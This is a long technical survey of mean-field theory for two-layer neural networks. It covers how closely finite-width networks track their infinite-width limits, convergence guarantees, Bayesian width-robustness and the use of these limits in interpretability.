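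Nitanda (2024), in *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks*, removed κ from this bound and obtained order 1/m. An extreme case shows why this is possible. If the loss were linear in ρ, the neurons would not interact, and even a single neuron would converge to exactly the right distribution, however slowly. The error from using m neurons therefore comes from the curvature of the loss, not the height of the energy barriers.

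The table shows what this changes for h = 1, with κ = e^(−1/τ) and all other constants equal to 1.

| Noise level τ | Width for a gap of 0.01, older bound | Width for a gap of 0.01, Nitanda's bound | Time scale of training, 1/(2κτ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 370 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 220,000 | 100 | 110,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 billion | 100 | 4.9 billion |

The required width is no longer a problem, but training still takes as long as before. Raising the noise level τ does not solve this, because strong noise blurs the solution. The noise acts on all d coordinates, so it keeps pushing a neuron that should point in one hidden direction into the d − 1 irrelevant ones. If τ has to shrink like 1/d to prevent this, the training time grows exponentially in d.

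Glasgow and Bruna make the same objection in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*: learning features with a two-layer network typically means lowering the noise during training, which makes the run time exponential. So noise keeps a moderately wide network close to its limit forever, but the limit may take exponentially long to learn anything in the tasks of most interest.

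### An equation for the coupling error

Without added noise, a proof has to rely on the forces between the neurons and the data. Glasgow and colleagues keep the neurons on the unit sphere, fix the output weights and write down how the displacement Δ_i between neuron i and its twin changes:

dΔ_i/dt = D_i Δ_i − (1/m) Σ_j H_ij Δ_j + ε_i.

The matrix D_i is the local Hessian, the derivative of a neuron's velocity with respect to its own position. It determines whether two nearby neurons separate or converge. The interaction Hessian H_ij describes how displacing neuron j changes the velocity of neuron i. The source ε_i keeps adding new error, which, leaving out logarithms, includes the sampling error of the m neurons, at most of order d^(3/2)/√m, a similar error of order √(d/n) from the n training samples, and terms quadratic in the displacements.

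The H_ij form a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so the interaction term on its own could never increase the sum of the squared displacements. The standard proof doesn't use this property and instead replaces both the local Hessians and the H_ij with their largest possible size.

### Slow neurons are insensitive neurons

For the target He_4 in 10,000 dimensions, the local Hessian alone makes the gap between two neighbouring neurons grow at the relative rate 3α². The alignment α grows at the relative rate α², so the gap grows in proportion to α³. As α rises from 0.01 to 1, the gap increases by a factor of 100³, or one million, whereas Grönwall's inequality gives an upper bound of e^15,000 on that factor.

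Glasgow and colleagues call the underlying property self-concordance, meaning that a neuron's local Hessian is at most a constant times its velocity, divided by α. A neuron near the saddle moves slowly, but it is also insensitive to small perturbations. By the time it becomes sensitive, it is moving fast, so the period in which perturbations grow quickly is short. For general k, a perturbation at time s grows by a factor of about (α_t/α_s)^(k−1) by time t. For a typical neuron, whose alignment starts near 1/√d, this factor is at most d^((k−1)/2).

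Some neurons start with alignment much closer to zero, and over an unlimited time a small change to them could grow far more. But their alignment also takes much longer to grow. If α has not doubled by time t, the change grows by a factor of at most 2^(k−1). Otherwise, enough time has passed to bound the factor in terms of the elapsed time. This gives a bound of order (t − s)^((k−1)/(k−2)) for every neuron, which for k = 4 is the elapsed time to the power 3/2.

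### Two stability conditions

The first condition in the general theorem of Glasgow and colleagues is that a small change to any neuron grows by at most a factor polynomial in d and the training time T. They call the largest growth factor J_max.

A bound on J_max alone isn't enough, because an error in one neuron can cause errors in others. Suppose one neuron's error grows by a factor of 1,000 as the neuron leaves the saddle. Through the interaction term, that error displaces a second neuron still near the saddle, and the displacement grows by another factor of 1,000 when the second neuron leaves. A long chain of such steps produces exponential growth, even though no single neuron amplifies an error by more than 1,000.

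The second condition limits how much one neuron's displacement spreads to the others. A neuron displaced by one unit pushes on the others, and the displacements this push causes per unit of time then grow until some later time. J_avg is the average of the resulting displacements over all neurons that are not yet near a teacher neuron, and it must be at most of order 1/T.

Single-index targets with k of at least 4 satisfy this for two reasons. In high dimensions, scattered neurons are almost orthogonal, so they barely affect each other. Neurons with different initial alignments also leave the saddle at very different times, so only about 1/T of them are leaving during any unit of time. The paper suggests that a polynomial J_max is necessary in standard settings, but calls the need for the condition on J_avg "mysterious".

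Even with J_avg of order 1/T, the handovers could still multiply the error by about e^√T, or 5 × 10^30 for T = 5,000. The theorem therefore also assumes local strong convexity, meaning that close to a teacher neuron, the local Hessian pulls neighbouring neurons together at a rate at least proportional to the square root of the remaining loss.

This last phase is hard to analyse because the coupling error, the obvious quantity to track, can rise near a teacher neuron while the network is correcting itself. Suppose that nine tenths of the neurons are in the right place and one tenth are displaced by 1, all in the same direction. The interaction term then pushes every neuron back at a speed of 0.1, including those already in the right place, so the average distance from the right place initially grows at the rate 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.08. Glasgow and colleagues solve this by adding a second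 quantity that measures how lopsided the displacements are and falls in such situations.

Constructing that quantity requires a symmetry assumption. The teacher must have finitely many neurons, and for any two of them, some rotation must map one to the other while leaving the data and the initial distribution unchanged. Two neurons at any angle satisfy this condition, as does a ring of evenly spaced neurons. The authors do not believe that all these conditions are necessary.

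### A polynomial width for single-index targets

The main application is a single-index target y = g(u·x) plus noise, with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and neurons that start uniformly on the sphere. The network's activation function equals g, which is even and has only non-negative Hermite coefficients, the first nonzero one at degree k ≥ 4. Let T be the time at which the infinite-width network reaches a loss of δ² above the noise. For sufficiently large d, if the width is at least d^(13k) and the number of training samples is at least d^(11k), then with high probability the function error stays below 3δ² up to time T. At k = 2, neurons leave the saddle at almost the same time, and the condition on J_avg fails.

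The paper's introduction gives a training time T of order d^(k/2), but its theorem proves that T is at most of order d^((k−2)/2), with a further factor of δ^(−(k−1)) for the accuracy. The theorem's exponent is the one that applies, and it matches the earlier estimate of the waiting time. For He_4 in 100 dimensions, it gives a time of order 100 instead of 10,000.

To the authors' knowledge, this was the first proof that polynomially many neurons are enough to follow the mean-field dynamics for a polynomially long time. But for k = 4, the width d^(13k) is d^52, or 10^104 neurons in 100 dimensions. The search takes about 50 units of time there, so the old exponential bound with L = C = 1 gives 5 × 10^23 neurons for a function error of 0.01. With these constants, the new bound is smaller only above roughly 700 dimensions. It shows how the sufficient width grows with d but doesn't help in choosing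 a width.

### A loss that falls fast enough

The 2025 theorem allows for a slow start to training, but it requires a teacher with finitely many neurons, and its error bound holds only until the infinite-width network reaches a chosen loss. In 2026, Glasgow and Bruna removed both restrictions for tasks in which the mean-field loss falls quickly. They assume nothing about the loss landscape near the solution.

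The proof starts from the fact that the local Hessian shrinks as the network learns. Like the velocity, it is an average that contains the residual y − f(x) as a factor, so it vanishes when the residual does. If ℓ_t is the mean-field loss at time t, minus the loss due to label noise, the local Hessian is at most C√ℓ_t for some constant C.

Since the interaction term cannot amplify the displacements, taken as a whole, a nudge grows over the entire run by at most a factor of e^(CS), where

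S = ∫ √ℓ_t dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

The exponent here stays bounded if S is finite, whereas the exponent Lt in Grönwall's inequality grows without limit over time. If ℓ_t = (1 + t)^(−c) with c > 2, then S = 2/(c − 2), which is 2 for c = 3 and 0.5 for c = 6. If c ≤ 2, S is infinite.

A finite S also limits how far the neurons move. Their speed is at most C√ℓ_t, so none travels further than CS, and their distribution converges to one that reproduces the target exactly. The theorem therefore applies only to targets that some infinite network can represent without error.

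### Why the outputs stay close when the neurons do not

Bounding the amplification factor does not bound the error, because the source keeps adding to it. After time t, the displacements can be as large as about e^(CS) t/√m, which grows without limit as t increases. A bound that does not grow with time can be proved for the function error, but the authors expect that none can be proved for the coupling error in general.

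Near convergence, look at a single direction in the space of all displacements. Let μ be the eigenvalue of the interaction Hessian for this direction, X the displacement along it and e the source. Then

dX/dt = −μX + e,

and X approaches e/μ. A displacement X changes the squared output by μX². The source is itself the effect of a small discrepancy in the output, of size ε ≈ 1/√m, and a direction that hardly affects the output receives hardly any force from it. In the worst case, e = √μ · ε.

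With 10,000 neurons, ε = 0.01. In a nearly flat direction with μ = 0.000001, the source is 0.00001 and the displacement gradually grows to 10, a thousand times ε. This adds 0.000001 × 10² = 0.0001 to the function error, which equals 1/m. Neurons move further in flatter directions, but the same displacement there changes the function less.

This calculation neglects terms quadratic in the displacements. Because the displacements keep growing, Glasgow and Bruna can control these terms only up to a time t* of order m^(1/6). After t*, they use a much simpler argument. Neither network's loss can rise under gradient flow, so if both losses are small at t*, they stay small. The two networks must then nearly agree, because both nearly fit the target.

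At time t*, the mean-field loss is about (m^(1/6))^(−c) = m^(−c/6). For c of 6 or more this is no larger than the Monte Carlo error, and otherwise it dominates. Hence, if ℓ_t falls like t^(−c) with c above 2, the function error at all times is at most

poly(d) · m^(−min(1, c/6)),

where poly(d) stands for some power of d and logarithms are left out. (For the case where only the finiteness of S is known, the informal version of the theorem prints the rate as d^(1/3)/m, but the proof gives (d/m)^(1/3), which is also what the formula approaches as c falls to 2.)

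| Decay exponent c | Exponent of 1/m in the bound | Extra neurons for a bound 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.42 | 63,000 times as many |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10,000 times as many |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1,000 times as many |
| 6 or more | 1 | 100 times as many |

For a million neurons, m^(1/6) is only 10, so the proof compares the two networks directly for only a short time. Its guarantee for the rest of training relies on both having learned the target. This is enough to show that the finite network learns, but it explains little about how the two networks reach the target when training is long and difficult.

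The constants are again very large. Suppose the loss begins to fall only after a burn-in time B, which the theorem takes to be at least 1. The quantity that has to be small is then

exp(20C(B + c/(c − 2))) · d/m.

With the smallest permitted values, C = B = 1, and c = 6, the exponential is e^50, so the bound requires about 5 × 10^23 neurons per input dimension for a function error of 0.01. The bound is still polynomial in d if the burn-in time is of order log d, because the exponential is then a power of d, but it is exponential in d if the burn-in time is itself a power of d.

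For this reason, the 2026 theorem doesn't replace the 2025 one. At k = 4, the search alone takes time of order d. The end of the run is also too slow. The training time in the 2025 theorem corresponds to a loss that falls only like t^(−2/3), because a few neurons start so close to zero alignment that they align very late.

The theorem also covers finitely many training samples and discrete steps, with separate error terms for each. The neurons may move freely or stay on the sphere, but the activation function must be smooth, so the ReLU does not qualify, though a smoothed version can. The theorem assumes fixed output weights. Glasgow and Bruna believe it extends to trained output weights, since a finite S keeps them bounded, but they have not checked all the details.

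### Slower decay

When c = 2, S diverges only like log t, so e^(CS) grows like a power of t. Glasgow and Bruna still obtain a bound that holds at all times. It shrinks with width as m^(−1/(3 + 5C)), where C is at least 1. In the best case this is m^(−1/8), so making the bound 100 times smaller takes 10^16 times as many neurons.

For c below 2, the same estimate gives a factor that grows faster than any power of t. If the loss falls like 1/(1 + t), for instance, S up to time 100 is about 18, and with C = 1 the factor is about e^18, or 70 million, which is still far less than e^100. The version of the paper from 13 November 2026 leaves open whether a better proof exists for this range or whether there is a counterexample in which the finite network departs from its limit. The question matters in practice because many tasks do not reach a decay of t^(−2), as the paper notes, citing the slow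 power laws that researchers measure in real training.

### Does the loss fall fast enough in practice?

Glasgow and Bruna checked their decay condition on a family of artificial targets. Each target depends only on the first input coordinate, and a parameter γ, set to 1, 2, 4 or 8, controls its smoothness. When d = 2, γ is roughly the number of derivatives that the density of the teacher's neurons has. They approximated the infinite-width network with a ReLU network of 32,768 neurons, trained both layers on 1,024 points with a step size of 0.1 up to time 512, and plotted the cumulative integral of √ℓ_t.

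| Smoothness γ | d = 2 | d = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | integral keeps growing | integral levels off |
| 2, 4 and 8 | integral levels off | integral levels off |

In 128 dimensions, the integral levelled off at higher values for the rougher targets. The failure at γ = 1 and d = 2 fits the theory well. For a variant of this task, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues proved in 2026 that the loss near the solution falls like t^(−(γ+1)), which at γ = 1 is the borderline rate t^(−2). The loss still went to zero in this run, so the finite network learned the target even though the theorem does not apply.

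The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. The theorem's assumptions do not cover the ReLU or trained output weights. A run up to time 512 is also too short to show clearly whether the integral converges or grows logarithmically. At c = 2, the second half of the run adds only about log 2, or 0.7, to the integral if ℓ_t is close to t^(−2). The experiment also uses a finite network to measure the infinite network's loss, but this is unlikely to cause a serious error, because doubling the width, doubling the number of data points or halving the step size changed the results very little.

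In a second experiment, Glasgow and Bruna solved the continuity equation directly on a grid instead of using a finite network, with neurons on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions. The loss fell fast enough to satisfy the condition for smooth target densities, but for a singular one it converged to zero too slowly.

### Which limit comes first

The condition that S be finite is older than the 2026 theorem. Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020), in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, used it to study the deviation of a finite network from the infinite one, magnified by the square root of the width:

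g_t(x) = √m (f_m(x) − f(x)).

As m tends to infinity at a fixed time t, g_t approaches a random function with a definite distribution. This is the dynamical central limit theorem. The limit obeys

g_t(x) + ∫ E[Γ_{t,s}(x, x′) g_s(x′)] ds = ḡ_t(x),

where s runs from 0 to t and the average is over the training inputs x′. On the right, ḡ_t is the magnified deviation of the twins, which is pure sampling error. The integral is the network's response to its own earlier deviations, and the function Γ, which depends only on the mean-field path, gives the strength of that response.

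Suppose first that the neurons start as random draws from the final distribution ρ_∞, so that training no longer changes the infinite network. If ρ_∞ is a local minimum, the finite network's response to its sampling error can only counteract that error. Averaged over a long training run, the finite network is therefore at least as close to the limit as a network of fresh draws from ρ_∞ would be without further training.

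For an ordinary start, Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues assume that the infinite network ends up fitting its training data exactly and that S is finite. They prove that if the output weights are trained, the long-run average of g_t² on the training data tends to zero, so the error eventually falls below the Monte Carlo level. In their experiments, student networks with 128 to 2,048 neurons learned from a teacher with two, and the deviation times m shrank during training. With a penalty on large weights, they prove only that the error ends up no larger than the Monte Carlo error, provided that the final distribution consists of isolated points with enough curvature around each and that the neurons converge fast enough.

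The 2020 theorem gives a better rate than the 2026 result under a weaker condition, but the two differ in the order of the limits. The 2020 theorem lets the width go to infinity first and then the time, and the paper leaves the opposite order out of scope. Glasgow and Bruna describe the older theorem's condition as a decay of t^(−4), but the theorem needs only a finite S, for which any c above 2 is sufficient.

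An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the function error is

1/m + e^t/m².

Multiplied by m, this is 1 + e^t/m. If m goes to infinity before t does, the second term vanishes and the limit is 1, which corresponds to the Monte Carlo error. This limit misses how the error grows over time at a fixed width. With a million neurons, the second term overtakes the first at t ≈ 14, and at t = 20 the error is almost 500 times the Monte Carlo error. The prediction is accurate at any given time if the network is wide enough, but the required width grows exponentially with time.

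In real networks, the quadratic terms in the equation for the displacements correspond to e^t/m². They vanish in the infinite-width limit, so the proof of the 2020 theorem doesn't require estimates of them. Glasgow and Bruna do have to estimate them, which is why they can follow the dynamics only up to a time of order m^(1/6) and need c of at least 6 for the full 1/m rate. But their theorem applies to a network of fixed width trained for any length of time, whereas the 2020 theorem doesn't specify a width at which its prediction begins to hold.

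## Learning guarantees carried over from infinite to finite width

A small gap between a finite network and its infinite-width limit is useful only if the infinite network learns. A learning guarantee for the finite network therefore requires proving that the infinite network reaches a low loss by some time T and bounding the difference between the two networks' outputs up to T. This bound gives a sufficient width. Some results about the infinite network provide such a T, while others show only that training cannot converge to a suboptimal solution.

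### Global convergence without a rate

Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that if the distribution of neurons converges during training, it converges to a global minimum of the loss. Their theorem has two main conditions: a neuron's output must scale with its weights in a simple way, as a σ(w·x) does with a, and the initial distribution must cover every direction a neuron could take, which is impossible in a finite network.

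The proof works by contradiction. Suppose training settles at a distribution whose output f is not optimal, and define

g(w) = E[(y − f(x)) σ(w·x)],

the correlation between the remaining error and a neuron with weight vector w. If g were zero for every w, no small change to the population would lower the loss, and by convexity f would already be optimal. So g differs from zero somewhere. Say it reaches 0.2, and take a neuron with a > 0 in the region where g exceeds 0.1. Its weights follow

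da/dt = g(w), dw/dt = a ∇g(w).

The output weight a grows by at least 0.1 per unit of time. Because a is positive, w moves towards larger values of g, so the neuron never leaves the region and a grows without bound. This contradicts the assumption that the population of neurons converges. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, call such a region an escape region.

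The condition on the initial distribution ensures that some neurons are in the region. Neurons move continuously, so if they cover all directions at the start, training can change how densely they cover them but cannot leave any direction uncovered. A further technical condition keeps the slope of g from vanishing on the region's boundary. Without it, neurons could leave the region while the network is still slightly away from its final state.

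This argument gives neither a training time nor a width. Suppose the escape region consists of all directions within 60 degrees of a hidden direction in 100 dimensions. Only about one random direction in 20 million lies there, so the output weights of the neurons in the region would have to reach about 20 million to change the network's output by 1. If those weights grow at a speed of 0.1, that takes 200 million units of time. A network with 10,000 neurons would probably have none in the region. Training can go much better than this, because neurons that start elsewhere may move into the region, but the proof doesn't estimate how many do.

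Chizat and Bach also show that the limits in width m and training time t can be taken in either order. Some finite width is therefore enough for any given accuracy, though the theorem gives no value for it. Their experiments suggest that it can be small. In a two-dimensional example with a teacher of four ReLU neurons, a student with 5 neurons failed, while students with 10 and 100 succeeded. On several synthetic problems, training needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest perfect solution has. The obvious alternative, fixing neurons on a grid and training only their output weights, is a convex problem, but it requires 10^d neurons in d dimensions with just ten grid points per coordinate.

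The theorem assumes that training converges. Chizat and Bach consider failure to converge unlikely but could not rule it out. Petit and colleagues keep this assumption and extend the result to smooth variants of the ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, and to a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. They also allow each neuron to have several output weights. This case is harder because the vector of output weights can change direction as it grows, and may then move the neuron away from the directions that reduce the loss.

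The argument requires trained output weights, because a neuron with a fixed output weight cannot escape by growing. Combining the theorem with the long-time error bounds of Glasgow and Bruna does not give a guarantee for finite networks, because those bounds require the infinite network's loss to fall fast enough, and the theorem gives no rate.

### How fast the loss falls near a solution

Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, proved a convergence rate for infinitely wide ReLU networks with both layers trained. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the target is itself an infinitely wide ReLU network. Its neurons have a smooth density that is positive in every direction, and so do the student's neurons at the start. If the initial loss is small enough, the loss falls at least as fast as t^(−c),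 where

c = 2(β − 1)/d

and β is the number of derivatives the target function has (in the mean-square sense). The theorem requires β to be at least d + 2.

A power law appears because fine detail takes a very long time to learn. In a simplified version of the problem with periodic boundaries, a ripple of frequency k in the density of neurons decays at a rate proportional to k^(−d), where d is the number of input coordinates. With two coordinates, a ripple of frequency 10 lasts 100 times as long as one of frequency 1, and with ten coordinates, just doubling the frequency makes a ripple last about 1,000 times as long. A smoother target has weaker fine ripples, so less of the loss depends on these slow corrections.

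| Input dimension d | Derivatives the theorem requires | Resulting decay exponent c | Derivatives needed for c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.2 | 31 |
| 100 | 102 | 2.02 | 301 |

The exponent c always exceeds 2, the threshold above which Glasgow and Bruna's error bound holds for all time. But their bound also contains the factor e^(CS), where S, the integral of the square root of the loss, is 2/(c − 2). When the target has only the minimum number of derivatives, S equals d, so in 100 dimensions the factor would be at least e^100. For a width polynomial in d to suffice, the number of derivatives would have to exceed the minimum by a fixed proportion of d.

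Even then, the results can't be combined, because Glasgow and Bruna's proof needs a smooth activation function. They believe they could adapt it to the ReLU if the neurons stay on the unit sphere, but if neurons can approach zero, the gradients become too unstable for their method. The convergence rate of Chizat and colleagues therefore does not yet yield a finite width that is sufficient.

The rate is also local, meaning that it applies only when the initial loss is below a threshold, for which the theorem gives no numerical value. Such a restriction may be unavoidable, since earlier work had found finite ReLU networks with local minima that are not global. But Chizat and colleagues saw convergence in all their experiments. For the ReLU, they used two input coordinates, 800 neurons each for student and teacher, and a uniform initial distribution. The loss fell slightly faster than the theorem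 guarantees. These experiments suggest that bad local minima are rare in this problem, although two input coordinates are a very easy case.

### Learning one coordinate at a time

Targets that depend on only a few coordinates allow a more complete guarantee. *The merged-staircase property* (2022), by Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz, treats inputs whose d coordinates are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. An example is

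y = x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3.

As with a single-index model, symmetry reduces the number of variables in the mean-field equation. The target ignores all coordinates except the first three, so a neuron's other d − 3 weights matter only through their combined effect on w·x. When there are many of them and each is small, their contribution is close to a Gaussian variable with standard deviation r, the length of that part of w. The equation then needs only five variables to describe a neuron, however large d is: its output weight a, its weights u1, u2 and u3 on the first three coordinates, and r.

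At initialization, u1, u2 and u3 have typical size 1/√d, which is practically zero when d is large. Take a neuron with a = 1 in a network whose output is still close to zero. Its weight on coordinate i moves at the speed

du_i/dt = E[y x_i σ′(w·x)].

While the three weights are zero, σ′(w·x) is independent of x1, x2 and x3, so the speed is proportional to E[y x_i]. This average is 1 for i = 1, because the target contains x1 on its own, and 0 for i = 2 and i = 3, so only u1 starts to grow.

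As u1 grows, σ′(w·x) begins to depend on x1, and its Taylor expansion contains a term proportional to u1x1. Since y x2 also contains x1, the two now correlate, which sets u2 in motion. Once u1 and u2 are both nonzero, the expansion contains u1u2x1x2, which correlates with y x3 and moves u3. If the averages of the first three derivatives of σ are all 1, the early motion is

du1/dt = 1, du2/dt = u1, du3/dt = u1u2,

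which gives u1 = t, u2 = t²/2 and u3 = t⁴/8. Each weight starts more slowly than the one before it, but none of the delays depends on d.

For the target x1x2x3 alone, the same calculation gives

du1/dt = u2u3, du2/dt = u1u3, du3/dt = u1u2.

In the limit of infinite dimension, all three weights start at exactly zero and stay there. In 10,000 dimensions they start at about 0.01, and if all three are positive, they obey du/dt = u² and take about 100 units of time to grow large. A single-index target with information exponent k = 3 has the same delay. The product x1x2x3 is equally complex in both targets, but the sum also contains simpler terms that help the neuron learn the product.

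A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. For example, x1 + x2 + x1x2x3 has the property because x3 is the only new coordinate in the last term. Abbe and colleagues show that the property is necessary for mean-field networks to learn the target by SGD from a number of samples proportional to d. It is also sufficient except for special choices of coefficients.

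For targets that the network learns this way, the training time needed at infinite width does not depend on d. The short-time bounds then show that a width independent of d is enough, although it can be very large. For x1x2x3 alone, the training time grows like √d, and the same method would give a width exponential in √d.

A kernel fixed before training gains nothing from the simpler terms. It has to allow for every choice of three coordinates, and there are 161,700 of these when the dimension d is 100, so the number of samples it needs grows like d³.

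### A quartic target

In *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent*, Mahankali, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended a mean-field analysis to a network of polynomial width trained on a finite sample. The target function is an even polynomial in one hidden direction, with quadratic and quartic terms. They trained only the first layer and kept each weight vector on the unit sphere, but otherwise left gradient descent unmodified. Many earlier proofs were for algorithms that trained the layers in separate stages or modified gradient descent in other ways.

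"Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent" proves that width, training time and number of samples can all be polynomial in the input dimension d. About d^3.1 samples are enough to reach an error that kernel methods cannot reach with far fewer than d⁴. For d = 100, ignoring constants, d^3.1 is about 1.6 million samples and d⁴ is 100 million.

The quadratic part of the target keeps the width polynomial. It makes the information exponent 2, so the delay is short enough for an exponential error bound to suffice. Glasgow and Bruna list this proof among those that rely on Grönwall's inequality. For a purely quartic target such as He_4, this argument fails and the 2025 theorem of Glasgow and colleagues is needed.

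The sample count in Mahankali and colleagues' theorem is probably far from optimal, since single-pass SGD needs only about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, to find a hidden direction when k = 2. The theorem is therefore better evidence that gradient descent can outperform kernels than a guide to how much data or width a network needs.

### The same targets at infinite and polynomial width

All these results follow a particular training path. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, ask instead whether infinite width changes which targets a network can learn at all. They replace gradient descent with Bayesian learning. It starts from a prior, here independent Gaussian weights, and multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by

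exp(−m b L̂),

where L̂ is the mean squared error on the training samples and b controls how strongly the data count. The result is the posterior, and the learned network is a random draw from it.

The difficulty of a target is measured by its reduced entropy,

s = −(1/m) log P(error ≤ ε),

in the limit of large m. Here P is the probability under the prior, and the error is the mean squared error over all inputs. A random network of width m thus happens to compute the target to accuracy ε with probability of about e^(−ms). That is a tiny number, but the data favour such networks by a factor whose exponent is also proportional to m. Width cancels from the comparison. The expected error exceeds ε by at most s/b, so b = 100s limits the excess to 0.01 in a very wide network, however large s is.

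The main theorem concerns families of targets, one for each input dimension d. Under mean-field scaling, the following statements are equivalent:

- The infinite-width posterior learns the targets from polynomially many samples.
- The posterior at some polynomial width learns them from polynomially many samples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes them.

Each statement also holds exactly when the reduced entropy grows at most polynomially in d. An infinite network therefore has no advantage over networks of polynomial width, at least at this coarse level. It also has no disadvantage, whereas in the kernel limit even parities can require more than polynomially many samples. (A parity is the product of a set of ±1 coordinates.)

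### Compression and conservation

The proof has to go from an infinite network to a small one and back. The first step, compression, picks a small set of neurons that reproduces the infinite network's output on every input. With one hidden layer, this is ordinary random sampling. Draw M neurons from the learned population and suppose that each neuron's output lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of the M outputs misses the infinite network's output by more than 0.1 at a given input with probability at most 2e^(−M/200). There are 2^d possible inputs, so the probability of such a miss anywhere is at most

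2^(d+1) e^(−M/200).

For d = 100, this falls below 1 at about 14,000 neurons. Some set of about 14,000 neurons therefore matches the infinite network to within 0.1 on all 10^30 inputs at once. For d = 1,000, about 140,000 are enough. (Gaussian output weights have no upper limit, so the actual proof first cuts off the largest ones, which raises the required width.)

In deeper networks, sampling alone is not enough, because the data could influence each neuron slightly in a huge number of directions. Vaintrob and Hänni split these directions by how much the neurons' activations vary along them. The variances sum to at most 1, so at most 1/λ directions have a variance of λ or more. The small network keeps the neurons' behaviour in these directions and replaces the learned values in all the others with fresh random noise from the prior. This replacement changes the output by at most a polynomial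 factor times √λ. With λ = 0.0001, the network keeps at most 10,000 directions, and √λ is 0.01.

Conservation is the step from a small network back to a wide one. The proof starts with a network of W neurons that computes the target and replaces each neuron with m/W copies. The output stays the same because it is an average over neurons. An exact copy has probability zero under the prior, so the proof lets each weight deviate by up to a small amount ρ. Requiring one Gaussian weight to lie within ρ of its target adds about log(1/ρ) to the negative log-probability. With one hidden layer, each neuron adds about (d + 1) log(1/ρ), plus a term for the size of the weights. For d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, the first part is about 465. Since s is also measured per neuron, it does not grow with the number of copies.

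These two steps show that small networks exist. To show that the posterior also generalizes from its samples, Vaintrob and Hänni use compression again. Every typical draw from the posterior lies close to some network in a fixed class with polynomially many parameters. With polynomially many samples, training error and true error nearly agree for all networks in that class at once, so a posterior that fits the samples also fits the target.

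### What the equivalence leaves open

The theorem assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed on the 2^d points with coordinates ±1. The activation function must be Lipschitz, not a polynomial, and bounded, which excludes the ReLU. The number of layers is fixed, and the exponents in the polynomials grow with it, so "polynomial" can mean a very high power of d. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that the constants are practical, and they take the existence of the mean-field limit from earlier work. Widths that are finite but larger than any polynomial in d need further work, because the fluctuations between neurons are harder to control there.

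The main limitation for practical training is that the theorem does not cover gradient descent. Vaintrob and Hänni explicitly do not claim that training algorithms find the posterior. For example, a network with a few dozen neurons can compute the product of 20 coordinates out of 100, so by the theorem the Bayesian learner needs only polynomially many samples, even as the number of coordinates in the product grows with d. For gradient descent, extending the calculation for x1x2x3 to 20 coordinates gives du/dt = u^19. Starting from u = 0.1, learning takes time of order 10^18, with constants left out. Both the finite and the infinite network can represent this target, but neither would learn it in any realistic run.

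The theorem also does not compare how the two networks evolve during training, and the polynomial-width learner may need a different number of samples than the infinite-width learner.

### Predicting the neurons themselves

Predicting what individual neurons learn is a stricter test of a limit theory. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel applied this test to modular addition in *Grokking as a First-order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Neural networks trained on this task are known for grokking, in which they first memorize the training examples and later, often abruptly, begin to answer new ones correctly.

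Neel Nanda and colleagues had already examined a trained network and worked out how it solves the task. It represents numbers as angles and combines them with trigonometric identities, so that a full turn returns to zero. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel instead started from a Bayesian mean-field theory of a two-layer network and calculated the distribution of the neurons' weights at infinite width.

In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren report that the trigonometric mechanism emerges from this calculation and that the predicted distribution matched experiments very precisely at large but realistic widths. The theory also predicts a sharp transition from memorizing to generalizing, and the fraction of all possible examples at which it occurs. In the memorizing phase, the network behaves much like a fixed kernel.

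The result is stronger evidence than a match in loss, because networks with equal losses can contain quite different neurons. But it was obtained for one highly symmetric task, with Bayesian learning and a different loss function from the one Nanda and colleagues used. The two analyses also found related but distinct versions of the trigonometric method. The good agreement here does not show that ordinary SGD would produce the same distribution of neurons, or reach it in a comparable time.

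Dmitry and Lauren also describe a simple test of the mean-field assumption. They trained a wide two-layer network on a task with two input coordinates, and the neurons' weight vectors formed a pattern like a four-leaf clover. They then trained 2,048 new neurons one at a time, each against the fixed output of the trained network. Together, the new neurons formed the same pattern and gave a very similar loss. When they used the output of a more kernel-like network instead, the new neurons did not reproduce that network's distribution. In the first network, each neuron's behaviour therefore depended on the others only through their combined output, as the mean-field equation assumes. This is an easy case because there are only two input coordinates, and 2,048 neurons cover a plane densely.

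### The case for using limits in interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's answers by the mechanisms inside it. Dmitry and Lauren argue that every such explanation compares the real network with a simplified model, and that infinite-width limits are a good source of such models. On modular addition, the theory would have supplied the trigonometric mechanism even if nobody had found it by inspection. They prefer mean-field limits to kernel limits for this purpose because a kernel limit fixes the hidden neurons before training, which leaves little to interpret.

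The equivalence theorem gives this argument some support. Vaintrob and Hänni conclude that the mechanisms in the mean-field equations don't require infinitely many neurons, since a polynomial-width network can produce the same outputs. But their proof builds the polynomial-width network from the infinite one. A network trained from scratch by gradient descent could compute the same function in a different way, and the mechanism found in the limit would then be the wrong explanation for it.

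Dmitry and Lauren caution that the theorems placing a network in the mean-field or kernel regime require widths that are enormous compared with the amount of training data, and no real model is that wide. They therefore think one can only ask whether a particular mechanism in a real model resembles one of the limits, not which regime the model is in. Circuits for modular addition look like mean-field behaviour, while recognising handwritten digits looks more like a kernel method. They also expect the approach to work best for shallow models, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones.

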